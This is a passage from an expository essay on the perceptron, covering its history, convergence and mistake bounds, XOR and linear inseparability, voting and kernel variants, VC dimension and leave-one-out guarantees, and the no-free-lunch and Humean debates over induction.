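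Other accounts date the first proofs later. Murphy, Gray and Stewart (2017), in *Verified Perceptron Convergence Theorem*, name Seymour Papert in 1961 and then H. D. Block in 1962 as the first they know of. Hardt and Recht consider Block's proof more complicated than Novikoff's, and report that Papert's book with Marvin Minsky also traces a simple analysis to Papert's 1961 paper. Novikoff's account, which favours Rosenblatt's group, is the better guide to who came first because he was writing at the time and cited work from 1960. Novikoff himself contributed a proof about a page long.

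His report shows that the squared length of the weights must grow at least as fast as a constant times M², and at most in proportion to M, and concludes that M cannot grow forever. The report does not contain the formula (R/γ)², but it follows from his two inequalities in one line, which is presumably why Mohri and Rostamizadeh credit him with the first bound based on the margin.

The lecture notes also state that Shmuel Agmon, and separately Motzkin and Schoenberg, discovered the theorem in 1954 while studying systems of linear inequalities. The problem is the same, since each training example amounts to one inequality, y(w·x) > 0. But Novikoff, who learned of Agmon's paper after finishing his own work, wrote that none of its correction procedures was identical to the perceptron's. Agmon therefore has priority for closely related methods, but not for this theorem. Orabona suspects that this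 version of the perceptron outlived the others Rosenblatt described because Block and Novikoff gave simple proofs for it.

### Computer-checked proofs and a recent use

Murphy and colleagues wrote a perceptron and its convergence proof in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. Their perceptron is given a maximum number of passes, and they proved that for separable examples some maximum is always large enough for training to finish, whatever the starting weights. Given a separator, the proof also provides an explicit limit. Without the maximum, their perceptron would run forever on inseparable examples.

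Bryant, Huerta y Munive and Foster (2025), in *Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL*, used a different proof checker, Isabelle, and included the explicit ceiling (R/γ)² and a learned threshold. They call the algorithm a semi-decision procedure for linear separability because it stops and produces a separator if one exists, but never reports that none exists. Both groups proved their results for exact arithmetic, although most software rounds numbers. Bryant and colleagues have also explored using generative AI to adapt their proofs to rounded arithmetic.

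Researchers still use the theorem. In *Learning Depth-3 Circuits with Polynomial Savings*, Chen, Fatehpuria and colleagues (2026) studied how quickly an algorithm can use its errors to learn an unknown circuit with three layers of AND and OR gates. With n inputs of 0 or 1, memorizing every answer takes about 2ⁿ steps. Their algorithm cuts this to 2ⁿ⁻ᶜⁿ, where c is a positive constant that depends on how fast the circuit's size grows with n. The main ideas came from Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

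The algorithm leaves a small random set of inputs free and runs a separate perceptron for each setting of the others. In the full version, each perceptron's features indicate whether certain blocks of the free inputs have certain values. The analysis relies on the fact that the ceiling on corrections depends only on the length of the examples and the margin, not on the number of features.

A simpler version in the same paper also uses the ceiling to determine when to stop training a perceptron. Chen and colleagues proved that a separator with a known margin exists for most settings, so they can calculate the ceiling in advance. If a perceptron makes more errors than the ceiling allows, its setting must be one of the exceptions, and the algorithm stores the answers for that setting instead.

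## When no line separates the examples

Exclusive-or (XOR) is true if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has the same four examples as OR, except that (1,1,1) has the label -1. Starting from zero weights and taking the examples in the same order as before, the rule misclassifies all four.

| Example | Label | Score before | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | -1 | 0 | (-1,0,0) |
| (1,0,1) | +1 | -1 | (0,0,1) |
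| (1,1,0) | +1 | 0 | (1,1,1) |
| (1,1,1) | -1 | 3 | (0,0,0) |

After one pass the weights are back at zero. The second pass therefore repeats the first, and training never ends.

A different order or starting point would not help, because no weights get all four examples right. Such weights would need

w₀ < 0 and w₀ + w₁ + w₂ < 0

for the two examples labelled -1, and

w₀ + w₂ > 0 and w₀ + w₁ > 0

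for the two labelled +1. Adding the first pair makes 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂ negative, and adding the second pair makes it positive, which is a contradiction. Three out of four is possible, since the OR weights (-1,2,2) fail only on (1,1,1). If the four inputs are equally common, as Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar note, every line is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

The run itself contains another proof. The weights are the sum of label times input over all corrections, so their return to zero means that

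-(1,0,0) + (1,0,1) + (1,1,0) - (1,1,1) = (0,0,0)

If some w classified all four examples correctly, y(w·x) would be positive for each, and so would the total. But the total is w·(0,0,0), which is zero, so no such w exists. The same argument works whenever some of the examples, multiplied by their labels and by positive numbers, add up to zero. The converse follows from a theorem Paul Gordan published in 1873, so every finite list of inseparable examples has such a sum. This includes the squares and circles that move about the 400-sensor grid. Counting the 80 squares and 64 ten-wide circles three times each, and the 52 squares and 64 eight-wide circles four times each, gives a total of zero on every sensor and on the constant input.

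### What the weights do in the long run

The convergence proof limits the length of the weights to R√M after M corrections, but this limit keeps growing if the corrections never stop. The perceptron cycling theorem gives a fixed limit for any finite list of examples, separable or not, however long training lasts. In the XOR run, the weights never get longer than √3. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert discussed the theorem in their book *Perceptrons* (1969), and H. D. Block and S. A. Levin published a proof in 1970.

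If the inputs are whole numbers, only finitely many weight vectors fit within the fixed length. A run that keeps making errors must therefore end some pass with the same weights as an earlier pass. If the examples are always presented in the same order, the run repeats itself from then on. The corrections made in between add up to zero, which proves that no separator exists. Someone who saves the weights after each pass will eventually see either an error-free pass or a repeat.

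The weights can be far more informative than the errors. The rule gets the earlier pair of examples, at 0 with the label -1 and at 0.01 with the label +1, wrong for 10,001 passes. After the first pass, the weights are (0, 0.01). If both examples were at 0, the weights would instead return to their starting values of (0, 0), showing that training would cycle forever and that no line separates the examples. With many inputs, though, there are so many possible weight vectors that the first repeat may take too long to be of use.

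### Testing for a separator directly

A faster test uses linear programming, the problem of making a weighted sum of unknowns as small or as large as possible while they satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Here the unknowns are the weights and one extra number s, which can't be negative. The task is to find the smallest s for which some weights satisfy

y(w·x) ≥ 1 - s

for every example. Zero weights satisfy this with s = 1, so the answer is at most 1. If a separator exists, multiplying it by a large enough number makes every y(w·x) at least 1, and the answer is 0. If none exists, the answer is exactly 1, because any smaller s would make every y(w·x) positive. For XOR, it is 1.

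How long this takes was a famous open problem. Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method of 1979 solves linear programs in weakly polynomial time, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations can grow with the number of digits in the data (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of operations depends only on the number of unknowns and inequalities. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) lists it among several AI results on linear programming from the same week.

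This means that the number of operations needed to test for separability has an upper limit that depends on the number of examples and inputs but not on the margin. The perceptron rule has no such limit. It needs about a hundred times as many corrections if the two examples above are 0.001 apart instead of 0.01. Existing software could already run the test quickly on most data, so the new algorithm matters mainly for theory.

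When the answer is 1, the test gives no useful weights. Finding the weights with the fewest errors is a harder problem. It is NP-hard, meaning a fast method for it would also solve a huge class of other problems quickly. The methods used in practice are meant to find good weights rather than the best ones, and the choice among them depends on why no line separates the examples.

### Wrong labels or the wrong inputs

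Examples can be inseparable because some labels are wrong, or because the true rule is not a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. Four examples are too few to tell which cause applies, since the XOR examples are the same as the OR examples with one wrong label. It is often possible to tell from a longer record of errors.

Suppose an experimenter records the OR examples ten times, in the usual order, and mislabels only the last one, a (1,1,1), as -1. On the first pass through these 40 examples, the rule makes its usual nine corrections and reaches (-1,2,2). It makes no more errors until the mislabelled example, which changes the weights to (-2,1,1). On the next pass, corrections on (1,0,1), (1,1,0) and (1,0,0) restore (-1,2,2), and the rule makes no more errors until it reaches the mislabelled example again. Each pass after the first therefore has four errors in 40. If the experimenter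 instead records the XOR examples ten times, the rule gets all 40 wrong on each pass.

Occasional wrong labels tend to produce short bursts of errors. The mislabelled example fails on every pass, and correctly labelled examples fail just after it while the weights recover. If the inputs cannot express the rule, whole groups of correctly labelled examples fail, and more data does not make these errors rarer. Rechecking the labels of the examples that fail most often is a practical way to distinguish the two cases.

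A check for labelling errors can mislead when the sensors miss something that distinguishes the classes. If two pictures from different classes give identical sensor readings, one label will look wrong even though both are correct. Relabelling would not help, but adding a sensor might.

### A ceiling on errors for inseparable data

Freund and Schapire extended the mistake bound to data that no line separates. Choose any vector u of length 1 and any margin γ above zero. Each example has a shortfall, the amount by which it misses that margin:

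d = max(0, γ - y(u·x))

The shortfall is zero for an example on the correct side at a distance of γ or more. Let D be the square root of the sum of the squared shortfalls. The number of errors is then at most

((R + D)/γ)²

The rule makes few errors if some line would separate the examples with a good margin after small adjustments to a few of them. The bound holds for every choice of u and γ, and when D is zero it equals the bound from the convergence theorem.

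The proof turns inseparable data into separable data. It gives each example in the sequence a private extra input of size Δ, which is zero for all the others. A separator can use the private input to make up that example's shortfall. The squared length of the examples rises to at most R² + Δ², and the margin falls to γ/√(1 + D²/Δ²), so the convergence theorem allows at most

(R² + Δ²)(1 + D²/Δ²)/γ²

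errors. This is smallest when Δ² = RD, where it equals (R + D)²/γ². The private inputs don't change any prediction, because the weight on each is still zero when its example arrives. The perceptron therefore makes the same errors with them as without them.

An example counts each time it appears, so D and the ceiling grow from pass to pass. Mohri and Rostamizadeh proved another version that adds the shortfalls without squaring them. If L is the sum of the shortfalls divided by γ, the ceiling is (R/γ + √L)². The table compares both ceilings with the noisy OR run, taking u as (-1,2,2)/3 and γ as 1/3. The mislabelled example then has a shortfall of 4/3, and the others have none.

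| Passes | Examples seen | Actual errors | Ceiling with squared shortfalls | Ceiling with plain shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 84 | 51 |
| 10 | 400 | 46 | 318 | 132 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 406 | 2,042 | 634 |

After one pass, both upper bounds on errors exceed the number of examples, so they are useless. Over many passes, the bound that uses unsquared shortfalls grows by about four errors per pass, which is the true rate here. Mohri and Rostamizadeh point out that neither bound is always lower. Squaring loosens the bound here because the only shortfall is four times the margin.

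For XOR, neither version can rule out the perceptron getting every example wrong. For any line, the four values of y(u·x) add up to zero, so the shortfalls add up to at least 4γ per pass.

One way to deal with noise is therefore to fix the number of passes in advance instead of training until there is a pass without errors. The experimenter accepts some errors, which will be few if some line has a small total shortfall, but must still choose which weights to keep.

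### Keeping, voting and averaging

The final weights are a poor choice if the last example is a bad one. In the noisy OR run, every pass ends with the weights (-2,1,1), which get only one of OR's four inputs right, (0,0). One example earlier, the weights were (-1,2,2), which get all four right.

The pocket method, which Freund and Schapire credit to Stephen Gallant, keeps a copy of the weights that have classified the most examples in a row without an error. When the current weights have a longer streak, they replace the copy, and the copy left at the end of training is the result. A more careful version also requires the new weights to make fewer errors on the whole training list. In the noisy OR run, the copy is (-1,2,2).

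Freund and Schapire's own method, the voted perceptron, keeps every weight vector that occurs in training:

1. Run the perceptron rule as usual.
2. Each time the weights change, store the old ones with a count of how many examples they survived.
3. To classify a new example, let each stored vector predict +1 or -1, with as many votes as its count.
4. Give the answer with more votes.

On each later pass of the noisy OR run, (-1,2,2) is in use for 35 of the 40 examples, so it wins every vote.

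Averaging is simpler. After every example, whether or not there was an error, the program adds the current weights to a running total and uses the total as the final weights. Each vector contributes its score instead of only the sign, and prediction needs only one vector. Over a later pass of the noisy OR run, the average is about (-1, 1.93, 1.95), which classifies all four OR inputs correctly.

Freund and Schapire tested these methods on 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They trained ten perceptrons, one to recognize each digit, and chose the digit with the highest score. After ten passes over the raw pixels, the error rate on the test images was 13.5% with the last weights, 8.1% with voting and 8.3% with averaging. Voting after a single pass had an error rate of 8.5%, still well below that of the last weights after ten. Their theory covered only one pass,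 and they could not explain why later passes improved the results.

Voting or averaging cannot make up for inputs that cannot express the rule. On XOR, the weights averaged over a pass are (0, 0.25, 0.5), which classify only two of the four examples correctly.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

We can conclude little about Rosenblatt's perceptrons from the failure on XOR alone, because their inputs were the outputs of cells, not raw sensor readings. Adding a single cell that responds only when both sensors are on lets a perceptron compute XOR. Minsky and Papert asked which patterns a perceptron still cannot recognise when each cell can compute any function of its inputs but sees only part of the grid.

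One of their examples is parity, the question of whether the number of lit sensors is odd. They proved that at least one cell must be connected to every sensor. They used a general theorem about symmetry, but the zero-sum argument from XOR gives a shorter proof. Suppose every cell is missing a connection to at least one sensor. For any given cell, all possible pictures can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only at one sensor the cell isn't connected to. The cell's output is the same for both pictures, but their labels are opposite, so the products of label and output cancel. The total over all pictures is therefore zero for every cell, and also for the constant input, so no weights can work. On the 400-sensor grid, parity requires a cell with 400 connections.

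Their other famous example is connectedness, or whether a figure is in one piece. Suppose each cell sees only a small region, and the figure has three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, the middle bar is joined to either the top bar or the bottom one. The figure is in one piece if the middle bar joins a different bar at each end. Otherwise, the top or bottom bar is left unconnected.

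If the bars are long enough, no cell receives input from both ends, so moving the left join from top to bottom changes the score by the same amount, a, wherever the right join is. Moving the right join likewise changes it by b. With both joins at the top, the figure is in two pieces, so its score S must be negative. Moving either join alone connects the figure, so S + a and S + b must be positive. Then S + a + b, which equals (S + a) + (S + b) - S, must be positive too. But with both joins at the bottom, the figure is in two pieces again and its score must be negative, which is the same contradiction as in XOR.

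Minsky and Papert also considered cells that each read a limited number of sensors, which can be scattered across the grid. No fixed number of sensors per cell is enough to determine connectedness on grids of every size. This result is more serious than the one about XOR because it shows that adding more cells of the same kind does not help.

### The reply, and the decline of the field

The usual reply is that these theorems concern only machines with one layer of trained weights. Adding a second layer of threshold units lets a network compute XOR. If one unit computes OR and another AND, a third can answer +1 when the first is on and the second is off. McCulloch and Pitts could have wired such a net in 1943, but in 1969 there was still no widely accepted way to train the hidden units. Later methods supplied one. Minsky and Papert knew that their proofs did not cover machines with more layers.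 They wrote that they expected the extension to be sterile, but presented this as an intuitive judgement that others should test.

Many accounts blame the book for the decline of neural network research. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes the history as a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. Olazaran argues that evidence alone never ends a scientific controversy, because the two sides can always keep disputing what it means. Persuasion, allies and resources also matter, and once one side has won, its view comes to look self-evident.

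Working from the mathematical side, Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar similarly conclude that the perceptron's limits were real and made the field more fragile, but that economics, hardware and the habits of research communities also shaped its decline. This seems right, because the theorems were just as true when the field revived and so cannot explain the decline alone. Minsky and Papert's unproved judgement about deeper machines would have discouraged researchers more than their proofs did.

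### Adding products of inputs

If a perceptron can't express the rule with its current inputs, one remedy is to add more inputs. For XOR, adding the product x₁x₂ is enough. The examples become (1,0,0,0), (1,0,1,0), (1,1,0,0) and (1,1,1,1), and the weights (-1,2,2,-4) separate them. The perceptron rule doesn't change. Starting from zero weights and taking the examples in the usual order, it makes 29 corrections, below the ceiling of 100, and stops at (-1,2,2,-5).

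Writing out every product soon becomes impractical. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and about 16 billion products of up to four of them. A kernel avoids this. It is a function that gives the overlap of two expanded examples directly from the original ones, and overlaps with past errors are all the perceptron needs for a prediction. For instance, leaving out the constant input,

(1 + x·x′)²

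is the overlap between two examples that have each been expanded to (1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂). Replacing the ordinary overlap with this function lets the rule learn XOR in 21 corrections. Freund and Schapire trace the combination of kernels with the perceptron to Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer in 1964.

They used the kernel (1 + x·x′)ᵈ on the handwritten digits, where d is the largest number of pixels multiplied together. The table gives their results after ten passes. The training errors are totals for all ten perceptrons.

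| d | Test error, last weights | Test error, voting | Errors during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 8.1% | 223,657 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.8% | 32,451 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 18,422 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 14,375 |
| 5 | 1.8% | 1.7% | 13,234 |
| 6 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 13,108 |

Most of the improvement comes from products of just two pixels. With raw pixels, the perceptrons made 25,461 errors on the first pass and were still making more than 21,000 per pass at the end. With d = 4, they made 7,977 on the first pass and only 163 in total over the twenty passes after the tenth. Test errors fell too, which suggests that the main problem was the inputs rather than the labels. The drop in training errors alone would not prove this, because a perceptron given enough products can fit wrong labels too.

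Voting matters less as d grows, because the data become separable or nearly so and the weights stop changing much. The results were good for such a simple method, but not the best of their time. A support vector machine, which finds the separator with the largest margin, had an error rate of 1.1% with the same type of kernel, and a combination of neural networks had 0.7%.

More products can also make learning slower. Khardon, Roth and Servedio (2011), in *Efficiency versus Convergence of Boolean Kernels for On-Line Learning Algorithms*, studied a kernel that covers every product of n inputs, each 0 or 1. There are 2ⁿ products, but each prediction is quick because the kernel is just 2 raised to the number of places where both examples have a 1. The ordinary perceptron makes a modest number of mistakes in learning the simple rule that the answer is +1 only if all n inputs are 1, but with this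 kernel, a badly chosen sequence of examples causes a number of mistakes that grows exponentially with n.

The sequence begins with an example of all 0s, labelled -1, and one of all 1s, labelled +1. The rule gets both wrong, and the second correction raises the weight of every product by 1. The examples after that have a twentieth of their inputs set to 1 and are all labelled -1. Each makes a very large number of products equal to 1, so its score is positive and the rule gets it wrong. The correction lowers only the weights of those products, and the examples overlap so little that the next one still has a positive score.

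Khardon and colleagues proved that such a sequence can contain e^(n/9600) examples of the last kind. That number does not reach 1,000 until n is about 66,000, so the proof does not count against small kernels like those in the digit experiments. But it shows that making examples separable does not guarantee fast learning. When every product is included, the squared length of an example can reach 2ⁿ, and the mistake bound grows with that squared length.

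## Judging predictions on examples not yet seen

A perceptron can fit any labels, including wrong ones, if its inputs include enough products, so a pass without errors does not show that its predictions on other examples are right. Suppose a perceptron trains on three of the four OR examples, starting from zero weights and keeping the usual order, and is then tested on the one left out. It always learns to fit the three perfectly, but its prediction for the missing example is wrong for (1,0,0), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0), and right only for (1,1,1).

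A perceptron can always fit three points that do not lie on one line, because they are separable whatever their labels. A fit is evidence only if it could have failed, and it supports a prediction only if there is also some reason to think that new examples resemble the old ones.

### How many labellings a line can fit

There are 2ᴺ ways to label N examples with +1 and -1. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of them a classifier with d weights can fit:

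L(N, d) = 2[C(N-1, 0) + C(N-1, 1) + … + C(N-1, d-1)]

Here C(N-1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N-1. The value of d includes the weight on the constant input, so it is 3 for points on paper. The formula is usually named after Cover and dated to a 1965 journal article. Cover credited several earlier proofs, including one by R. D. Joseph of Rosenblatt's laboratory, and traced their method to the 19th-century geometer Ludwig Schläfli.

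The formula requires the examples to be in general position, which on paper means that no three points lie on one line. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. Every labelling that a line can fit on the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating line passes through the new point, because a slight shift of that line puts the point on either side. Forcing the line through a point uses up one degree of freedom, so the number of such labellings is L(N, d-1), and

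L(N+1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d-1)

For example, a line can fit all eight labellings of three points. If the line has to pass through a fourth point, it can only turn about that point. In a full turn it crosses each of the other three points twice, which gives six labellings. In each of these six, a small shift of the line can give the fourth point either label, so four points allow 8 + 6 = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the four OR inputs, the missing two are XOR and its reverse.

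| Points on paper | Labellings a line can fit | All labellings | Share | New points left ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 75% |
| 4 | 14 | 16 | 88% | 57% |
| 6 | 32 | 64 | 50% | 38% |
| 10 | 92 | 1,024 | 9% | 22% |
| 20 | 382 | 1,048,576 | 0.04% | 10% |

If someone labelled four points by tossing a coin, a line would probably separate the two labels, so a perfect fit to four points is very weak evidence that the labels are related to the inputs. With 20 points, a line would separate coin-toss labels only about once in 2,745 tries, so a perfect fit is strong evidence.

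That conclusion depends on choosing the inputs before looking at the labels. A researcher who tries 2,745 unrelated pairs of measurements on the same 20 cases should expect about one of them to separate the classes by chance. The conclusion also depends on all labellings being equally likely. If all 20 labels are -1 because the other class is rare, some line will always fit them, so the fit is not evidence.

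More weights make a fit easier. When the number of examples N is twice the number of weights d, the weights can fit exactly half of the possible labellings. Cover called this number of examples, two per weight, the separating capacity. For pictures in general position, the 401 weights for the 20-by-20 grid can fit any labelling of up to 401 pictures, half the labellings of 802, and fewer than one in a billion of the labellings of 1,000.

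Real pictures are often not in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) proved in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that such pictures have at most L(N, r) separable labellings, where r is the number of independent directions in the data. If 336 of the 400 sensors are always dark, r is at most 65, and a perceptron can fit at most half the labellings of 130 pictures. Counting weights alone would make a fit to these pictures look much less impressive than it is.

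Even when a perceptron's fit is unlikely to be due to chance, the examples may not determine the label of a new point. Cover called a new point ambiguous if some separators of the examples classify it as +1 and others as -1, as two lines did with the earlier point (0, 3). If all separable labellings are equally likely, the chance that a new point is ambiguous is L(N, d-1)/L(N, d), shown in the last column of the table. With many weights and four examples per weight, a perceptron has almost no chance of fitting coin-toss labels, yet about a third of new points are still ambiguous. Cover noted that this calculation leaves out two things that help in practice: examples of a class tend to bunch together, and training tends to put the boundary between the bunches.

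### VC dimension

The VC dimension of a family of hypotheses is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. The initials stand for Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who introduced the idea in Moscow around 1970. For lines in the plane it is three, since they can label some sets of three points in all eight ways but no set of four in all 16. Vapnik (2005), in *Universal Learning Technology*, gives the value for n inputs and a threshold as n + 1, which is 401 for the grid. He compares the idea to the philosopher Karl Popper's demand that a theory be open to refutation, since no labels for a set of points can refute a family that fits every labelling of them.

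Once the number of examples N exceeds the VC dimension, the number of labellings a perceptron can produce grows much more slowly than 2ᴺ. For lines in the plane, Cover's formula simplifies to N² - N + 2. This slow growth lets us use a line's fit to known examples to bound its error on new ones. For example, if a line fits 500 examples drawn independently from one source, we can bound the probability that it is wrong on more than 10% of new examples from that source.

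The chance that some line fits all 500 examples but is wrong on more than 10% of new ones is below 6%, whatever the source is like. To show this, we can consider another 500 examples from the same source. A line that bad would almost certainly get at least 25 of them wrong. If we mix all 1,000 examples and split them at random into two halves, the chance that a given line with 25 or more errors has them all in the second half is at most 1 in 2²⁵, or about 1 in 34 million. Lines can label 1,000 points in at most 999,002 ways, so the chance that this happens for any line is at most 999,002/2²⁵, or about 3%. Doubling this bound more than allows for the small chance that a bad line gets fewer than 25 of the additional examples wrong.

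The argument works because it covers every line at once, including the one that training happens to pick. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain that a guarantee of this kind can hold for every source exactly when the VC dimension is finite. A program that memorizes its examples and guesses elsewhere has no such guarantee. Even when the VC dimension is small, the best hypothesis in the family may be poor. If the truth is XOR, for instance, no line gets all four inputs right, however many examples there are.

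By the same calculation, 401 weights require roughly 80,000 examples. A wide margin reduces this number. Vapnik limits the VC dimension of separators with margin γ to at most R²/γ² + 1. For a margin as wide as the one between the fixed square and circle, that limit is about 22 instead of 401.

Today's large networks often fit their training data perfectly and still predict well, so a perfect fit is not in itself a bad sign. These networks draw on families of hypotheses so rich that the VC guarantees place no useful limit on their error. A popular explanation for their accuracy is that training tends to select simple hypotheses among those that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this explanation is incomplete because no theorem connects this kind of simplicity with accuracy on new data.

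### Leaving one example out

For the perceptron there is a more direct argument, which needs only the mistake bound. Hardt and Recht credit it to a 1974 book by Vapnik and Chervonenkis and think it is probably about ten years older. It goes as follows:

1. Draw n + 1 examples independently from one source. Set one aside, train on the other n until a whole pass has no errors, and test the result on the one set aside. This is the same experiment as training on n examples and testing on a new one.
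2. Any of the n + 1 examples could equally well have been the one set aside. The chance of an error is therefore the average, over all n + 1 choices, of whether the test fails.
3. Now imagine training on all n + 1. The rule makes at most (R/γ)² corrections, so at most (R/γ)² different examples ever cause one.
4. Leaving out an example that never causes a correction gives the same final weights, and those weights classify it correctly.
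5. The test can therefore fail for at most (R/γ)² of the n + 1 choices.

Averaging over all the samples that the source might produce gives

chance of an error on a new example ≤ expected value of (R/γ)² / (n + 1)

The four OR examples illustrate step 4. The full run corrected every example except (1,1,1), which is also the only one the rule gets right when it is left out of training. Three failures out of four is a poor result, but the number of failures is limited by (R/γ)², which is at most 27 however many OR examples there are. With about 2,700 examples, the chance of an error is at most 27/2,701, or about 1%.

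Neither the number of inputs nor the VC dimension appears in the result. Hardt and Recht prove a version that also counts near-errors, where y(w·x) is positive but below 1. Counting these raises the numerator to (R² + 2)/γ².

The 1% is an average over possible training sets, so a particular set can do worse. The average implies only that the error rate exceeds 10% at most one time in ten. Mohri and Rostamizadeh present a guarantee that holds with any chosen probability. It applies to weights picked from a single pass by their record on later examples, and it adds a term for bad luck to the proportion of errors during that pass. At 95% confidence, that term is 39 percentage points with 2,700 examples and about 2.5 points with a million.

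### What happens when an assumption fails

The leave-one-out result assumes that all the examples, old and new, are drawn independently from the same source, which statisticians call i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". It also assumes that the examples are separable with a margin that doesn't shrink too fast.

A perceptron that has made no errors can start making them when the source of its examples changes. The earlier run with one square and one circle ended with a weight of 5 on each of the 12 corner sensors, -1 on each of the other 52 sensors that the square covers, and -1 on the constant input. These weights are always right as long as the shapes stay where they were. If someone then knocks the camera so that every shape moves four places to the right and four down, the square scores 15 - 13 - 1 = 1 and the circle scores 15 - 10 - 1 = 4, so the perceptron classifies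 both as squares. If the two shapes are equally common, the error rate rises from zero to 50%, which no one could have predicted from the old data.

If the examples are not independent, 2,700 of them may be no more useful than one. Suppose an experimenter draws a single OR example at random, copies it 2,700 times and trains on the copies. Each copy, taken alone, has the right distribution. If the example is (1,0,0), the trained rule outputs -1 for every input and is wrong on three of the four. If it is any of the others, the rule outputs +1 for every input and is wrong on one. The average error rate is 37.5%, but applying the formula without checking independence would give 1%. Near-copies cause the same problem in practice, for instance when hundreds of the pictures are frames from one video.

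Separability does not guarantee good predictions on new examples; the margin also matters. Suppose every picture has its own serial number, coded as an input that is 1 for that picture and 0 for all others, and a coin toss decides each picture's label. Any collection of such pictures is separable, because the weight on each picture's own input can be set to match its label. Training ends with a perfect fit, but the perceptron does no better than guessing on a picture with a new serial number. This does not contradict the theorem, because the margin shrinks as pictures are added. The expected value of (R/γ)² is about twice the number of pictures, so the ceiling on the error rate is about 200%.

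If the examples aren't separable at all, as with XOR, the rule never reaches a pass without errors, and the argument cannot start.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, show that no method can do without such assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. Someone has tried six kinds and wants to predict whether the other two are tasty. The two unknown labels have four possible combinations. Any prediction is right about both bowls in one combination, about one bowl in two combinations, and about neither in the fourth. Averaged over the four, every method is wrong half the time.

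Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. By this standard, a method that picks the hypothesis with the most errors on the training data is as good as one that picks the hypothesis with the fewest. The usual objection is that giving all four combinations equal weight means assuming that the six known bowls carry no information about the other two. Rao and colleagues, quoted by Sterkenburg and Grünwald, called this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers one algorithm must show that the real world favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must first justify the equal weights, and that he never did so.

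I.i.d. sampling doesn't remove the difficulty, because it restricts how examples are drawn but not which rule labels them. The objection doesn't affect a weaker theorem that needs no average. Under this theorem, every method that goes from data alone to a hypothesis does badly in some situation where another method does well. Every such method therefore has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some hypotheses over others.

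The perceptron's bias is easy to measure in the oatmeal case. There are 256 possible rules for which of the eight kinds are tasty, and a weighted sum with a threshold can express 104 of them. (Cover's formula gives 128, but it assumes points in general position, which the corners of a cube are not.) A perceptron can never learn the rule that a bowl is tasty exactly when it has an odd number of the three features, while a method that considers only odd-or-even rules would learn it at once.

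Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call the equal-weights assumption absurd for any real situation. They propose choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits, and argue that this works if the world has some structure, even if nobody specifies what it is. Their argument still depends on an assumption about the world, though a much weaker one than linear separability.

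### Whether learning theory answers Hume

Some learning theorists saw their work as a response to problems like Hume's. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2011) write in *Statistical Learning Theory* that the theory had a practical motive and also a philosophical one, which was to explain what allows us to draw valid conclusions from data.

An obvious objection is that the theorems assume new cases will resemble old ones, which Hume said we cannot prove. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe i.i.d. sampling as a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption, using the traditional name for this idea. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, go further and call such guarantees circular. No finite record can establish that the data are i.i.d., so a proof can include this only as an axiom. In their view, the axiom already contains the structure that the machine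 is supposed to discover. They say that a machine has learned a probability only if its estimates converge to the true value and it can derive that convergence from the record, without any such axiom. Their example is the probability of a sentence in a finite, idealized body of text.

Kim and Kang are right that no amount of data can prove the assumption, but calling the leave-one-out argument "circular" is too strong. The proof doesn't depend on what the source is like or which separator is correct. It uses the i.i.d. assumption only to establish that each of the n + 1 examples was equally likely to be the one set aside, and an experimenter can ensure that by shuffling. If there are 2,701 cards and (R/γ)² for the whole set is 27, then the chance of misclassifying a card set aside at random is at most 1%, wherever the cards came from. Hume's objection to induction doesn't apply to this step,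 because it is a deduction about a finite set of cards. The inductive step comes afterwards, when someone expects new cards to be like those in the set.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend learning theory in another way. They think Hume's argument and the no-free-lunch debate both wrongly assume that inductive methods need a general proof that the world is favourable to induction. Many learning algorithms take both data and a family of hypotheses that the user has chosen for the task. Theory can then show that an algorithm does about as well as that family allows. This is a good reason to prefer minimizing training errors to maximizing them, and it doesn't depend on the universe being orderly in general.

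The choice of family still needs a justification, which usually comes from experience. An engineer may expect the shapes to stay in place because the camera is bolted down, but that expectation relies on bolts having held in the past, so Hume's question applies again. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly concludes that machine learning has shown that inductive procedures can predict well, but that its success has not removed the philosophical problem.

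Learning theory therefore replaces the assumption that the future will resemble the past with more specific assumptions, which it also leaves unproved. The change is still useful because the original assumption is too vague to check, while people can inspect how someone collected the examples, look for copies and measure the margin. The theorems also quantify how much a given assumption guarantees, which Hume's principle of resemblance never did.

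### Testing on held-out data

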